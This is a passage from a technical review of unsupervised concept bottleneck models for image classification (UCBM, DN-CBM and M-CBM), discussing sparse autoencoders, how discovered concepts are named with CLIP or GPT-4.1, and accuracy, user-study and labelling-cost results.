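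A linear head with a sparsity penalty turns the remaining scores into class scores. Its weights are the same for every image, unlike those in SENN and LCBM. Early versions of the model relied too heavily on a single concept. Schrodi and colleagues therefore added concept dropout, which switches off concepts at random during training (10% on ImageNet and 20% on the other two datasets) to spread the head's weight over more concepts.

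### Accuracy and the number of concepts used

The table shows accuracy, with the average number of active concepts per image in brackets. Schrodi and colleagues considered VLG-CBM, which has a predefined concept set, the best existing CBM.

| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 80.9% | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| UCBM without a gate | 79.8% (3,000) | 75.2% (200) | 52.4% (1,825) |
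| UCBM, ReLU | 79.1% (48) | 74.6% (61) | 50.9% (162) |
| UCBM, JumpReLU | 79.5% (43) | 74.6% (62) | 51.2% (166) |
| UCBM, TopK | 79.3% (42) | 75.0% (64) | 51.2% (162) |
| VLG-CBM | 78.8% (3,019) | 75.4% (662) | 51.7% (1,383) |
| LF-CBM | 78.1% (4,238) | 74.4% (212) | 50.7% (1,820) |

With TopK, UCBM was 1.6 to 2.5 points less accurate than the black-box model. It was slightly more accurate than LF-CBM on all three datasets, but about half a point less accurate than VLG-CBM on CUB and Places365. These differences are small, and the models use very different numbers of concepts, so the table alone does not show which kind of concept is better.

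The gate itself lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0.5 points on ImageNet, 0.2 on CUB and 1.2 on Places365. It reduced the active concepts on ImageNet from 3,000 to 42, but most of the removed concepts had contributed almost nothing to the predicted class's score. Schrodi and colleagues also counted how many concepts account for 95% of that score. The gate reduced this number from 8.8 to 5.0 on ImageNet, from 5.8 to 5.3 on CUB, and from 46 to 25 on Places365. Readability therefore improved, but much less than the drop in active concepts suggests, and the 25 concepts on Places365 are still a lot to read for one photograph.

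The number of active concepts also depends on the settings. In the 2024 version, which had only the ReLU gate, Schrodi and colleagues reported 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet with 21 active concepts, fewer than half as many as in the published version. On Places365, the count rose from 51 in the 2024 version to 162 in the published version, while accuracy stayed at 50.9%.

At the other extreme, Schrodi and colleagues list 22 ImageNet classes for which one concept is typically enough, including goldfish, abacus, jigsaw puzzle and piggy bank. Golden retrievers and monasteries need considerably more. A concept that is enough on its own to recognise a jigsaw puzzle may be little more than a jigsaw-puzzle detector.

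To check for leakage, the researchers replaced the discovered dictionary vectors with random ones. The random vectors also gave good accuracy when the gate let many concepts through, but their accuracy dropped quickly as k shrank, while accuracy with the discovered concepts stayed high. They conclude that the gate controls leakage. The test does show that a few discovered directions carry more useful information than a few random ones, but a unit that detects a whole class would also pass it.

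The accuracy figures have small error ranges, such as ±0.009 points for TopK on ImageNet. These ranges cover three training runs of the gate and head with the same discovered concepts. They don't include variation from repeating the factorisation, which could change both the concepts and the accuracy.

Results also depend on the backbone. With two other ImageNet networks, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer, UCBM lost 4.1 and 3.1 points, even though the transformer version could use more active concepts. Schrodi and colleagues suspect that NMF suits the transformer's features less well and suggest trying sparse autoencoders.

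Because the backbone stays frozen, UCBM inherits its weaknesses. Both UCBM and the original network rely on texture more than people do, and both do worst on laptop computers, of which UCBM recognises only 20% and the original network 16%.

### Erasing part of an image

To test whether a concept responds to the part of the image it seems to represent, Schrodi and colleagues erased that part and recomputed the scores. In a photograph of a chainsaw, concept 1985, which appears to represent the saw blade, had the highest score. Erasing the blade lowered the concept's cosine similarity from about 0.5 to about 0.25 and moved it to fourth place.

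They did the same with three other photographs. When they removed an ostrich's head and neck, three concepts for these parts dropped out of the top five by score. Removing a rabbit's ears pushed one matching concept out of the top five, and so did removing a guitar's neck.

These results suggest that the concepts tested in the four images are probably related, at least partly, to the erased parts. But four hand-picked images are very weak evidence about 3,000 concepts. The blade concept also kept half its score after the blade was erased, so it probably responds to other parts of a chainsaw or its surroundings. Erasing part of an image also changes it in other ways, and *CBM-Bench* avoids such tests because they can introduce artefacts. A more convincing check would cover hundreds of randomly chosen concepts and compare each erasure with the removal of an unrelated area of the same size.

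Larger tests can give much worse results. *CBM-Bench* tested six supervised bottleneck models, not including UCBM, on artificial bird images in which one attribute replaced another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, although most had recognised about 95% of the concept labels on ordinary photographs. *CBM-Bench* also tests unsupervised models by switching units off and on in order of importance. This measures how much a prediction depends on a few units, but not whether a unit responds to, for example, a chainsaw's blade or the whole chainsaw.

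Schrodi and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 ImageNet concepts to see whether each had a single meaning. They looked at the nine highest-scoring image crops for each concept and judged that 88 concepts had a single meaning and 12 mixed several. If the same share holds for all 3,000 concepts, about 360 are mixtures. The real number could be higher, since they looked only at the top crops.

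### What users see

A UCBM explanation lists the concepts that contributed most to the class score. Because the concepts have no names, it shows the image crops that best match each one. For a picture of a tiger, these crops show striped fur, whiskers and the snouts of big cats. Explanations can also make sense of mistakes. For example, the model classified a picture of a station wagon reflected in a wheel as "car wheel", and most of the top concepts concerned wheels.

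Schrodi and colleagues checked 11 such explanations to see whether the five main concepts in each were visible in the picture. For UCBM, 49 of 55 were, compared with 16 for VLG-CBM and 14 for LF-CBM. LF-CBM's explanation for a picture of a broom, for example, included "mellow, flute-like sound" and "bagpipe". The sample is tiny and the researchers judged their own model, but the gap is large. UCBM's gate may contribute to it by removing concepts with low scores.

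In a user study, ten people with a background in machine learning compared explanations from UCBM and LF-CBM for 20 pictures each. They found UCBM's easier to understand in about 65–70% of cases and LF-CBM's in about 15%. To make the comparison fair, the researchers wrote descriptions for UCBM's concepts and found example images for LF-CBM's. UCBM's concepts don't normally have names, so participants judged a modified version of it. The study measured how clear the explanations seemed to participants, not whether they understood the model correctly.

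Naming thousands of concepts by hand would take too long, so Schrodi and colleagues tried GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images. They gave it nine crops per concept and prompted it for a description of one to three words. Most descriptions fit, but some were too narrow or wrong. GPT-4o labeled one concept "motorcycle racing", although the crops included a cyclist and a baseball player. The common element may have been protective gear. It labeled another "ocean textures", but the crops looked more like a starry sky. Abstract concepts and those not tied to an object were the hardest to describe. The researchers corrected descriptions or wrote their own where necessary.

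### Editing the head with a language model

The researchers also used GPT-4o to correct mistakes by changing the head's weights. They gave it a misclassified picture, the class scores, and the main concepts with their contributions and weights. They then asked it which weights to change to correct this picture's classification without affecting other pictures.

In one case, the model mistook a tench, a freshwater fish, for an eel, with scores of 7.05 for tench and 7.71 for eel. Concept 2088 contributed 5.27 to the tench score. GPT-4o divided the gap of 0.66 by 5.27 and proposed raising the concept's weight for tench by 0.125.

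This calculation is wrong, because a contribution is already the weight times the concept score. The weight was 0.34, so the score was about 15.5, and an increase of 0.043 would have closed the gap. The proposed change adds about 1.9 to the tench score, three times as much as needed. Errors like this may be why the researchers found that some proposals were too strong and broke other predictions. They therefore multiplied each change by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen on the training images, which halved this one. (In 2024 they had chosen the factor on the test images, which gives the best possible result rather than a realistic one.)

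The published prompt identifies the concepts only by number, so GPT-4o could propose this edit without knowing what concept 2088 represents. The example therefore shows that the head is easy to adjust, but not that the concepts helped anyone understand the mistake. The 2024 prompt did include descriptions, such as "blue dotted ray skin", which the researchers had written by hand for concepts from the first ten ImageNet classes.

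The paper shows three successful edits, which corrected the model's predictions for the tench, a flamingo it had classified as a goose, and a sea turtle it had classified as a volcano. None of the edits lowered overall accuracy, and the largest gain was 0.006 percentage points, or three of ImageNet's 50,000 test images.

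## Discovering concepts in CLIP and then naming them in DN-CBM

UCBM's concepts come without names. Discover-then-Name CBM (DN-CBM) can name its concepts with little extra work because it takes them from CLIP, which places images and words in the same space. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) first searched CLIP's image features for concepts, then named each one with the nearest English word, and only then trained a head for a particular task.

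In SENN, BotCL, LCBM and UCBM, class labels shape the concepts, either directly or through the backbone. DN-CBM discovers its concepts in CLIP, which learned from captions, so a task's class labels train only the head, and the same concepts can be used for many tasks.

### The sparse autoencoder

DN-CBM finds its concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Like the factorisations behind UCBM, an SAE describes each image's features as a sum of dictionary vectors, but a small network computes the coefficients. For features **a** with d numbers, it works in three steps:

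1. The encoder multiplies **a** by a weight matrix W_E, which gives one number for each of the h units.
2. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. The results are the activations z₁ to z_h.
3. The decoder multiplies the activations by a second matrix, W_D, to rebuild the d features.

The matrix W_D holds one vector of d numbers for each unit. This is the unit's dictionary vector, p. The rebuilt features are therefore

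â = z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + … + z_h p_h,

and a dictionary vector is what the decoder produces when only its own unit is active, with strength 1. Many SAEs also have biases. The one that De Santis and colleagues use, for example, subtracts a learned vector from the features before the encoder and adds it back after the decoder.

Training minimises

‖â − a‖² + λ₁(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_h).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the activations, which pushes most of them to zero for any one image. Without this penalty, an SAE with at least 2d units could copy its input, using one unit for the positive values of each feature and another for the negative values. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the units would be as hard to interpret as the original features.

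The penalty also shrinks the activations. Suppose an image contains a single concept with strength s, whose dictionary vector has length 1. The loss for an activation z is then (s − z)² + λ₁z, which is lowest at z = s − λ₁/2. The activation is therefore too low by λ₁/2, and a concept weaker than λ₁/2 gets an activation of zero. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that this shrinkage can hide subtle concepts. The usual alternative is to keep only the k largest activations, as in the TopK version of UCBM's gate.

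### Why there are more units than features

An SAE usually has more units than there are features, because a network may represent more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. Suppose a backbone describes each picture with only two numbers but has to record three concepts, using these directions:

- sunglasses: (1, 0)
- fog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- stripes: (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the SAE has three units and uses these vectors as both encoder weights and dictionary vectors. A picture that contains only sunglasses has features (1, 0). The encoder gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and the decoder returns (1, 0). The SAE has identified the right one of three concepts from only two features. PCA could not do this, because two features have at most two principal directions.

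If a picture contains both sunglasses and fog, its features are (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two units are active, but at half the correct strength. If all three concepts are present, their vectors cancel out and the features are (0, 0), so the encoder can't detect any of them. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts occur at once, which the sparsity penalty assumes.

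Rao and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity doesn't guarantee units a person will recognise. They still expected recognisable ones, because SAEs had produced them in language models.

### Training on unlabelled images

Rao and colleagues trained their SAE on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, and ignored the captions. Their main experiments used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which turns an image into 1,024 numbers. The SAE had 8,192 units, eight times as many.

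The SAE was trained without labels, but the researchers used labels to choose its settings. They tried five strengths of the L1 penalty and three dictionary sizes, and chose the combination based on how well CLIP could classify ImageNet images from the reconstructed features. This criterion favours accurate reconstruction but not interpretable units. The selected SAE had the weakest penalty and the largest dictionary they tried.

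SAE activations are also not always very sparse. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on a larger CLIP model. In one of these SAEs, an average ImageNet picture activated about 35% of the 6,144 units, or more than 2,000. A stronger penalty makes fewer units active but increases the reconstruction error.

### Naming a unit by its nearest word

Rao and colleagues named the units by computing a CLIP text vector for each of the 20,000 most frequent English words and assigning each unit the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the unit's dictionary vector. The paper's formula uses "arg min", which would pick the lowest similarity, but its overview of the method specifies the highest. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) give the same rule with "argmax" in *CFM*.

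The reasoning behind the rule is that a dictionary vector stands for an image that contains only one concept. CLIP's training places an image close to its caption, so the vector should lie close to a word people would use to caption such an image.

Suppose CLIP's space has three dimensions. Unit A responds to arch bridges and has the dictionary vector (2, 2, 1). Unit B responds to suspension bridges and has the dictionary vector (2, −2, 1). The table gives the cosine similarity between each dictionary vector and some invented word vectors.

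| Word or phrase | Vector | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| arch bridge | (1, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 0 |
| suspension bridge | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0.94 |
| bridges | (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| prague | (0, 1, 2) | 0.60 | 0 |
| lisbon | (0, −1, 2) | 0 | 0.60 |
| lemon | (−1, 0, 1) | −0.24 | −0.24 |

If the vocabulary contains only single words, both units get the name "bridges", although they respond to different things. Adding the two longer phrases gives each unit its own accurate name. If the vocabulary has neither the phrases nor "bridges", unit A becomes "prague" and unit B becomes "lisbon". (The rule as printed would call both of them "lemon".)

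Rao and colleagues observed these changes in two real units. The names "Prague" and "Lisbon" are related to the pictures, because Prague has a well-known arch bridge and Lisbon a well-known suspension bridge, but they would mislead a reader. Two other units were both named "tree". With a richer vocabulary they were named "christmas tree" and "tree in field", and without the word "tree" they were named "ornaments" and "branches". The units stayed the same in all these tests, and only the vocabulary changed.

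The rule also gives every unit a name, even when the best match is poor. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same approach but kept only names that passed a validation step. This left about 140 valid concepts in an SAE with 6,144 units, or roughly 2%. Some of the other units may still be meaningful but represent things that no single word describes.

Wittenmayer and colleagues found that the nearest-word rule worked well for general concepts but failed for more specific ones in their SAE, which learns both. If a general unit for turtles is always active when a unit for turtle shells is, the shell unit's dictionary vector may contain only what the turtle unit's vector lacks. The team therefore adds the vectors of the general units to that of the specific unit before looking for a word. *Concepts from Representations* instead uses a language model that accepts images to summarise the highest-scoring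 pictures.

### The gap between images and words

Another difficulty is that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in two completely separate regions of their shared space, as *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) measured the cosine similarities for photographs and their captions, which averaged about 0.3 between two images or two texts but close to zero between an image and a text.

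*Hide and Seek* (2026) models a text vector as the average of all text vectors, μ_text, plus a part t that is specific to the text. It treats images in the same way, with an average of μ_img. The model also helps to show how the gap could affect names. Suppose a dictionary vector contains some amount α of the average image, so that p = αμ_img + q, where q is the concept itself. Its product with a word's vector is then

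p·(μ_text + t) = p·μ_text + αμ_img·t + q·t.

The first term is the same for every word, so it cannot affect which word is chosen if the word vectors have equal lengths. The last term measures the fit between the word and the concept, which is what the rule is meant to measure. The middle term favours words that fit the average image, regardless of what the unit responds to. A bias like the one in De Santis and colleagues' SAE can absorb the average image and so reduce this term, but the SAE formula in *Discover-then-Name* has no bias.

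Subtracting the averages may not be enough. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) used SAEs to find concepts that occur only in image vectors or only in text vectors. Removing these concepts closed the gap, while subtracting the averages did not. If a unit stands for something that occurs only in image vectors, no word properly describes it, but the naming rule still gives it a name.

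### How well the names fit

Rao and colleagues tested the units and their names on 22 people they recruited internally. They ranked the 8,192 units by alignment, the cosine similarity between a unit's dictionary vector and its name, and drew five units at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they added nine of CLIP's original features, which an existing method, CLIP-Dissect, had named from the same vocabulary.

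For each unit, participants saw its name and twelve pictures, the four highest-scoring from each of three datasets. They rated on a five-point scale whether the pictures shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it.

| Alignment of the SAE unit | Result |
|---|---|
| High | Most consistent pictures |
| Intermediate | Less consistent |
| Low | Poor consistency, with some units showing no recognisable concept |

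Participants found the SAE's units clearly more consistent than CLIP's original features. The names of consistent units were usually accurate, but some units with a clear meaning had poor names. A larger vocabulary might fix this.

Five units per group are too few to show how many of the 8,192 units are meaningful, but the bottom group represents about a quarter of the dictionary, so many could lack a clear meaning. Given the trend, a designer could show the cosine similarity next to each name as a safeguard, or leave out units with a low one. As in the BotCL and LCBM studies, participants saw only the top pictures.

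A second test used SUN Attributes, a dataset of scenes labelled with 102 attributes. The researchers used the attributes as the vocabulary, dropped units that matched no attribute well, and merged units with the same name by taking their highest activation. They then used labelled held-out images to set the threshold above which each attribute counted as present.

They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correctly predicted attributes by the number that are either present or predicted. If an image has ten attributes and the model predicts ten, three of them correctly, the index is 3/17, or about 18%. The SAE's units scored 18.3%. Comparing each image directly with the text of each attribute in CLIP scored 22.0%, so this simpler method works better when a list of attributes is already available. The SAE's units still scored above the 15.7% reported for an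 earlier CBM under similar conditions, and the SAE was trained without these attributes.

### Accuracy on four tasks

To build a CBM, Rao and colleagues froze the SAE and trained a linear head on its activations, with an L1 penalty on the head's weights. They used the same 8,192 units for ImageNet, Places365, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table compares DN-CBM with a linear classifier on the CLIP features and three CBMs that have predefined concept sets. All five models use CLIP's ResNet-50.

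| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear classifier | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
| DN-CBM | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| CDM | 72.2% | 52.7% | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| LaBo | 68.9% | – | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| LF-CBM | 67.5% | 49.0% | 86.4% | 65.1% |

DN-CBM nearly matched the plain classifier on ImageNet and Places365 and was the most accurate CBM on both. It was 2.8 points behind the plain classifier on CIFAR-100, where LaBo did better. With a stronger CLIP model, ViT-B/16, it was at most 1.0 point behind the plain classifier on all four tasks. With the ResNet-50, choosing the best SAE for each task instead of sharing one between tasks raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.7 points.

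High accuracy is to be expected from this design, whether or not the units mean anything. Suppose the plain classifier computes a class score as w·a. The SAE rebuilds **a** as a sum of activations times dictionary vectors, so

w·a ≈ z₁(w·p₁) + z₂(w·p₂) + … + z_h(w·p_h).

Apart from the reconstruction error, a head that gives each unit j the weight w·pⱼ therefore reproduces the plain classifier, whether or not anyone can interpret the dictionary.

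The L1 penalty on the head works against this, but Rao and colleagues chose its strength by validation accuracy, from options that included zero. The table thus shows DN-CBM's performance with no limit on the number of concepts. De Santis and colleagues measured only 46.7% accuracy on ImageNet when about five concepts had to account for 95% of a class score.

### Removing the background from a bird classifier

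Names are useful if they let people find and correct a fault in a model. Rao and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-100, a dataset for telling landbirds from waterbirds. In the training images, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, so a model can classify them by the background alone. The test images also include the opposite combinations.

The researchers trained a head and kept only the five largest weights for each class. They then sorted the ten concepts by name:

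- For landbirds, "sparrow", "parrot" and "crow" were bird concepts, while "forest" and "clic" were not.
- For waterbirds, "gull" and "ducks" were bird concepts, while "landing", "beach" and "canoeing" were not.

| Test images | All ten concepts | Bird concepts only | Other concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
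| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

Keeping only the bird concepts raised overall accuracy by 6.6 points, and the gains came entirely from birds on the unfamiliar background. Keeping only the other concepts lowered accuracy on those birds to below 29%, far worse than guessing, because the model was classifying the background. The names were therefore good enough to separate most of the useful concepts from the harmful ones without any new training.

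The correction was incomplete. With only bird concepts, the model recognised 71.3% of waterbirds on land, compared with 91.4% on water. The units for gulls and ducks may respond partly to water, since most photographs of these birds contain some. Some names were also unhelpful. "Clic" doesn't describe anything visible, and "landing" could refer to a bird coming down on a lake.

This is an easy case for interventions, with two classes and ten concepts. The researchers also removed concepts for all images at once, which edits the head. They did not test whether a person could improve a prediction by correcting a wrong concept score for a single photograph, as the birder did in the woodpecker example.

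### Associations in place of visible content

Some of DN-CBM's explanations describe what is in the picture. When it mistook a water jug for a lemon, the main concepts were "yellow", "fruits" and "balloons", and the picture did contain a prominent lemon. Other explanations name things that are merely related to the picture:

- For a glacier, the concepts included "alps" and "everest".
- For a junkyard, they included "toaster", apparently because of the corroded metal.
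- For a brass memorial plaque, the strongest concept was "funeral", and "truth" was also among the top five.

In *Discover-then-name*, a later account of the method, Mahajan (2026) interprets names like "alps" as evidence that the model also uses a scene's appearance. That is plausible, but a user who reads "everest" cannot tell whether the unit responds to snow, steep rock or that particular mountain. Captions often mention places and occasions, so a rule that selects likely caption words will tend to produce such names.

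In other cases, the problem seems to lie in the unit itself. The model mistook an indoor bus station for an airport terminal, and "plane" was among its main concepts although the picture showed no plane. "Canoeing" was the strongest concept for a lagoon without a canoe. Rao and colleagues suspect that CLIP or the SAE had learned which things usually occur together. A better vocabulary would not solve this problem, because "canoeing" may fairly describe the pictures that activate the unit most.

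Explanations can also be circular. One of the main concepts for the class "cliff" was "cliffs", and one for "harbor" was "harbor". LF-CBM removes phrases that are close to a class name, but Rao and colleagues kept them to make the vocabulary independent of the task.

### Coarse concepts and the dependence on CLIP

DN-CBM is limited to the concepts its SAE finds. Rao and colleagues did not find fine-grained concepts such as the bird parts in CUB, so a user who needs "striped wing" may get nothing more specific than "sparrow". They suggest training much larger SAEs on more images. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead lets users add concepts that the SAE lacks.

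*CBM-Bench*, which shares a co-author with DN-CBM, measured whether the image regions that activate a unit look alike across pictures. DN-CBM's scores were low, and lower still on two datasets with small object parts. One probable reason is that DN-CBM uses CLIP's summary of the whole image, which loses much spatial detail. Most of the dictionary vectors pointed in clearly different directions, so the SAE was not just learning the same concept many times. But the vectors can vary between training runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) shows two dictionary vectors for CLIP features whose closest counterparts in other runs had cosine similarities of only 0.70 to 0.90.

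The naming rule also requires CLIP or a similar model, because a dictionary vector and a word can be compared only if they lie in the same space. An SAE can decompose the features of a network trained on knee x-rays, but that network has no text encoder for naming the results. De Santis and colleagues add that relying on CLIP limits DN-CBM's accuracy on specialised tasks and can introduce non-visual concepts.

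## Naming, labelling and relearning discovered concepts in M-CBM

DN-CBM keeps the units of its sparse autoencoder (SAE) and names each one with the nearest word, so a poor word makes the explanation misleading. De Santis and colleagues, who published the mechanistic CBM (M-CBM) in 2026, argue that a name is only a hypothesis about what a unit does, and a hard one to check. M-CBM therefore replaces each named unit with a new one trained to detect the named concept. The training labels come from a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text and labels photographs for the concept.

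Suppose an SAE unit responds strongly to red heads and weakly to red flowers, and the language model names it "red head". A bottleneck that used this unit directly might detect a red head in a photograph of a brown bird beside a poppy. In M-CBM, the language model should label that photograph as having no red head, and the new unit can learn not to respond to the flower. This makes the explanation more accurate, but if the original classifier relied on the flower, the new model no longer shows that.

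In M-CBM, the language model names concepts from images, so the method doesn't need CLIP and therefore works with any image backbone. De Santis and colleagues applied it to ordinary classifiers for CUB, ImageNet and a seven-class skin lesion dataset.

### From a trained classifier to a list of names

M-CBM first trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the features of the frozen backbone. Each concept costs money to label, so the researchers used at most four times as many units as features. On average, an image activated about 8 units on CUB, 17 on skin lesions and 39 on ImageNet. No single group of settings worked for all three datasets. The researchers judged each SAE by several measures and by looking at the top images for randomly chosen units, so the process still involves some human judgement.

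The next step removes units that are never or rarely active. De Santis and colleagues count the training images that activate each unit and discard units below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff by checking how well the classifier still works on the features that the SAE rebuilds:

recovered loss = 1 − (L(â) − L(a)) / (L(0) − L(a)).

Here L(a) is the classifier's loss on the original features, L(â) its loss on the rebuilt ones, and L(0) its loss when every feature is zero. If these are 1.0, 1.3 and 7.0, the recovered loss is 1 − 0.3/6, or 95%. Pruning may lower this figure by about one point, but in practice the drop was less than 0.2 points on each dataset. However, averaging over all images can hide the effect of a concept that matters only for a rare class.

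GPT-4.1 then names the remaining units. For each unit, it receives 10 images that activate the unit strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and 10 that do not activate it. Five of the non-activating images are random, and the other five are as similar as possible to the activating ones. The similar images help rule out names that are too broad. For example, if they also show small brown birds, then "small brown bird" is too broad. The prompt forbids class names, and GPT-4.1 must generate another name if it uses one.

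Finally, a text-embedding model turns each name into a vector, and M-CBM merges names whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.98.

| Dataset | SAE units | Concepts after pruning and merging | Cost of naming and labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 512 | 278 | $44 |
| Skin lesions | 512 | 73 | $12 |
| ImageNet | 8,192 | 2,648 | $424 |

De Santis and colleagues put the cost at $0.02 per concept for naming and $0.14 for labelling. For ImageNet's 2,648 concepts, that comes to about $424, of which labelling accounts for $371. The true total is slightly higher because GPT-4.1 names units before any are merged. Labelling also takes about two minutes per concept, or 88 hours for ImageNet if concepts are processed one after another.

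### Labelling 1,000 images per concept

M-CBM uses the SAE to decide which images to label. For each concept, it picks up to 500 images that strongly activate the original unit, normally from the top 5% of images that activate it. It adds an equal number of images that don't activate the unit, half random and half similar to the active ones. Both groups are spread across the classes so that the concept doesn't become tied to one class.

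GPT-4.1 receives 25 of these images at a time in a five-by-five grid and marks the concept as present or absent in each. It also receives a reference grid of the 25 images that most activate the original unit. Labelling all 1.3 million ImageNet training images for every concept would take 1,300 times as many labels and cost about $480,000 at the same price per label.

Most pairs of an image and a concept therefore have no label. M-CBM trains its new units only on Ω, the set of pairs that do:

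loss = (1/|Ω|) × the sum of BCE(ẑ, z) over all pairs in Ω.

In this formula, z is 1 if GPT-4.1 marked the concept as present and 0 if it marked it as absent, and ẑ is the new unit's predicted probability that the concept is present. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log ẑ when z = 1 and −log(1 − ẑ) when z = 0. Training also gives extra weight to each concept's rarer label.

Skipping the unlabelled pairs matters because many of the images in them show the concept. Suppose 1% of ImageNet's training images, or 13,000, show a striped wing, and 500 of these are labelled for it. Treating every unlabelled image as lacking the concept would mislabel the other 12,500.

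The selection also gives the new unit little training on images that activated the original unit weakly, because the labelled images come mostly from the extremes of the original unit's range. The head nevertheless uses the new unit's score for every image.

The new bottleneck is a single linear layer, so each of its units is a weighted sum of the same backbone features that the SAE used. A sparse linear head then predicts the class. With about five contributing concepts per class score, M-CBM classified 73.7% of CUB images correctly, compared with 76.7% for the black-box model.

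M-CBM's explanations are more specific than DN-CBM's. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, M-CBM's main concepts were "black mask across eyes", "gray body with white underparts" and "white wingbars on gray wings". DN-CBM's were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea", and it predicted the wrong species.

### How reliable the machine's labels are

De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with the human attribute marks for CUB. They used 293 attributes and 25 images for each.

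| What GPT-4.1 saw | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|
| Attribute name and a grid of images | 65.9% |
| The same, plus 25 reference images | 69.5% |
| Reference images, and one image at a time | 74.0% |

With M-CBM's normal procedure, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the human annotations in about 30% of cases. Some of these disagreements probably come from errors in the annotations, which are known to be noisy. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time helps, but would raise the cost of labelling ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250.

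Another experiment tested whether bad reference images mislead GPT-4.1. The researchers replaced five of the 25 reference images with pictures of a different attribute and placed one picture of that attribute among the images for labelling. GPT-4.1 wrongly marked 23.2% of these planted pictures as showing the target attribute, compared with 19.8% of the other images that lacked it. This difference could be due to chance.

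De Santis and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 relies mainly on the name. This helps if the name is right and some examples are bad. But it also suggests that good examples may not correct a wrong name, which is the problem M-CBM was designed to solve.

The quality of machine labels also varies widely between datasets. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from several models with human or exact ones. LLaVA, a smaller multimodal language model, had a precision of 0.92 on CUB, so the labels it gave were usually right, but its precision was 0.13 on computer-generated pictures of simple coloured objects. The researchers suspect that these pictures were too unlike its training data.

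A model can classify well without learning its concepts well. On the same simple pictures, LF-CBM identified the target object almost as well as a supervised bottleneck, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.99. But its concept scores reached only 0.31 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.99 for the supervised bottleneck. M-CBM's class accuracy therefore can't show whether its units have learned the concepts they are named after.

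### How well the new units predict their labels

De Santis and colleagues tested the units themselves using ROC-AUC, the probability that a unit gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image labelled "present" than to a randomly chosen image labelled "absent". Random guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

The researchers compared M-CBM with VLG-CBM, whose concepts come from a language model and whose labels come from GroundingDINO, a network that detects objects matching a text description. The original VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in images of the classes assigned to it, so its labels reveal the class. They therefore used a class-agnostic version, which looks for every concept in every image. They also repeated M-CBM with open models, using InternVL3.5 in place of GPT-4.1 and e5-large-v2 in place of the text-embedding model that compares names.

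| Average ROC-AUC | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-CBM with GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 80.6% | 88.9% |
| M-CBM with InternVL3.5 | 74.5% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| VLG-CBM, class-agnostic | 62.0% | 73.4% | – |

There is no VLG-CBM figure for ImageNet because labelling the dataset this way would have taken about 300 days on one GPU. M-CBM also did better on the most difficult concepts. On CUB, its worst tenth of concepts averaged 79.1%, while VLG-CBM's averaged 45.6%, which is worse than guessing.

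These results show that the backbone's features contain a signal that closely matches GPT-4.1's labels and that a unit can detect in new images, but that signal may not be the named concept. If GPT-4.1 marked "hooked bill" as present in every image of a hawk, even when the bill was hidden, a unit that detected hawks could score 100%. De Santis and colleagues similarly say that high scores show only that the concepts are consistent and learnable.

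The comparison between methods is weaker still, because each method predicts its own machine-made labels for its own concepts. VLG-CBM might have scored low because its concepts were impossible to see, the backbone did not encode them, or GroundingDINO labelled them badly. VLG-CBM's concepts for skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". M-CBM may also have had easier test images, if these were drawn from the same strongly active and inactive examples as its training images.

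Much of M-CBM's lead appears to depend on the models that name, merge and label its concepts. With the open models, the lead over VLG-CBM shrank from 28 points to 12 on CUB and from 7 points to 1 on skin lesions. Measuring how much the discovered concepts contribute would require having GPT-4.1 label VLG-CBM's list as well, on images chosen in the same way.

### What replacing a unit can lose

Some of M-CBM's concepts for melanocytic nevus, a common mole, refer to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that the highlighting caused this. When the relevant region was the skin around the mole, highlighting it changed the skin's appearance slightly, and GPT-4.1 may have described that change. Later steps would have turned the description into labels, a trained unit and a weight in the head. The original unit may have responded to something else around the mole, such as how sharp its border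 was.

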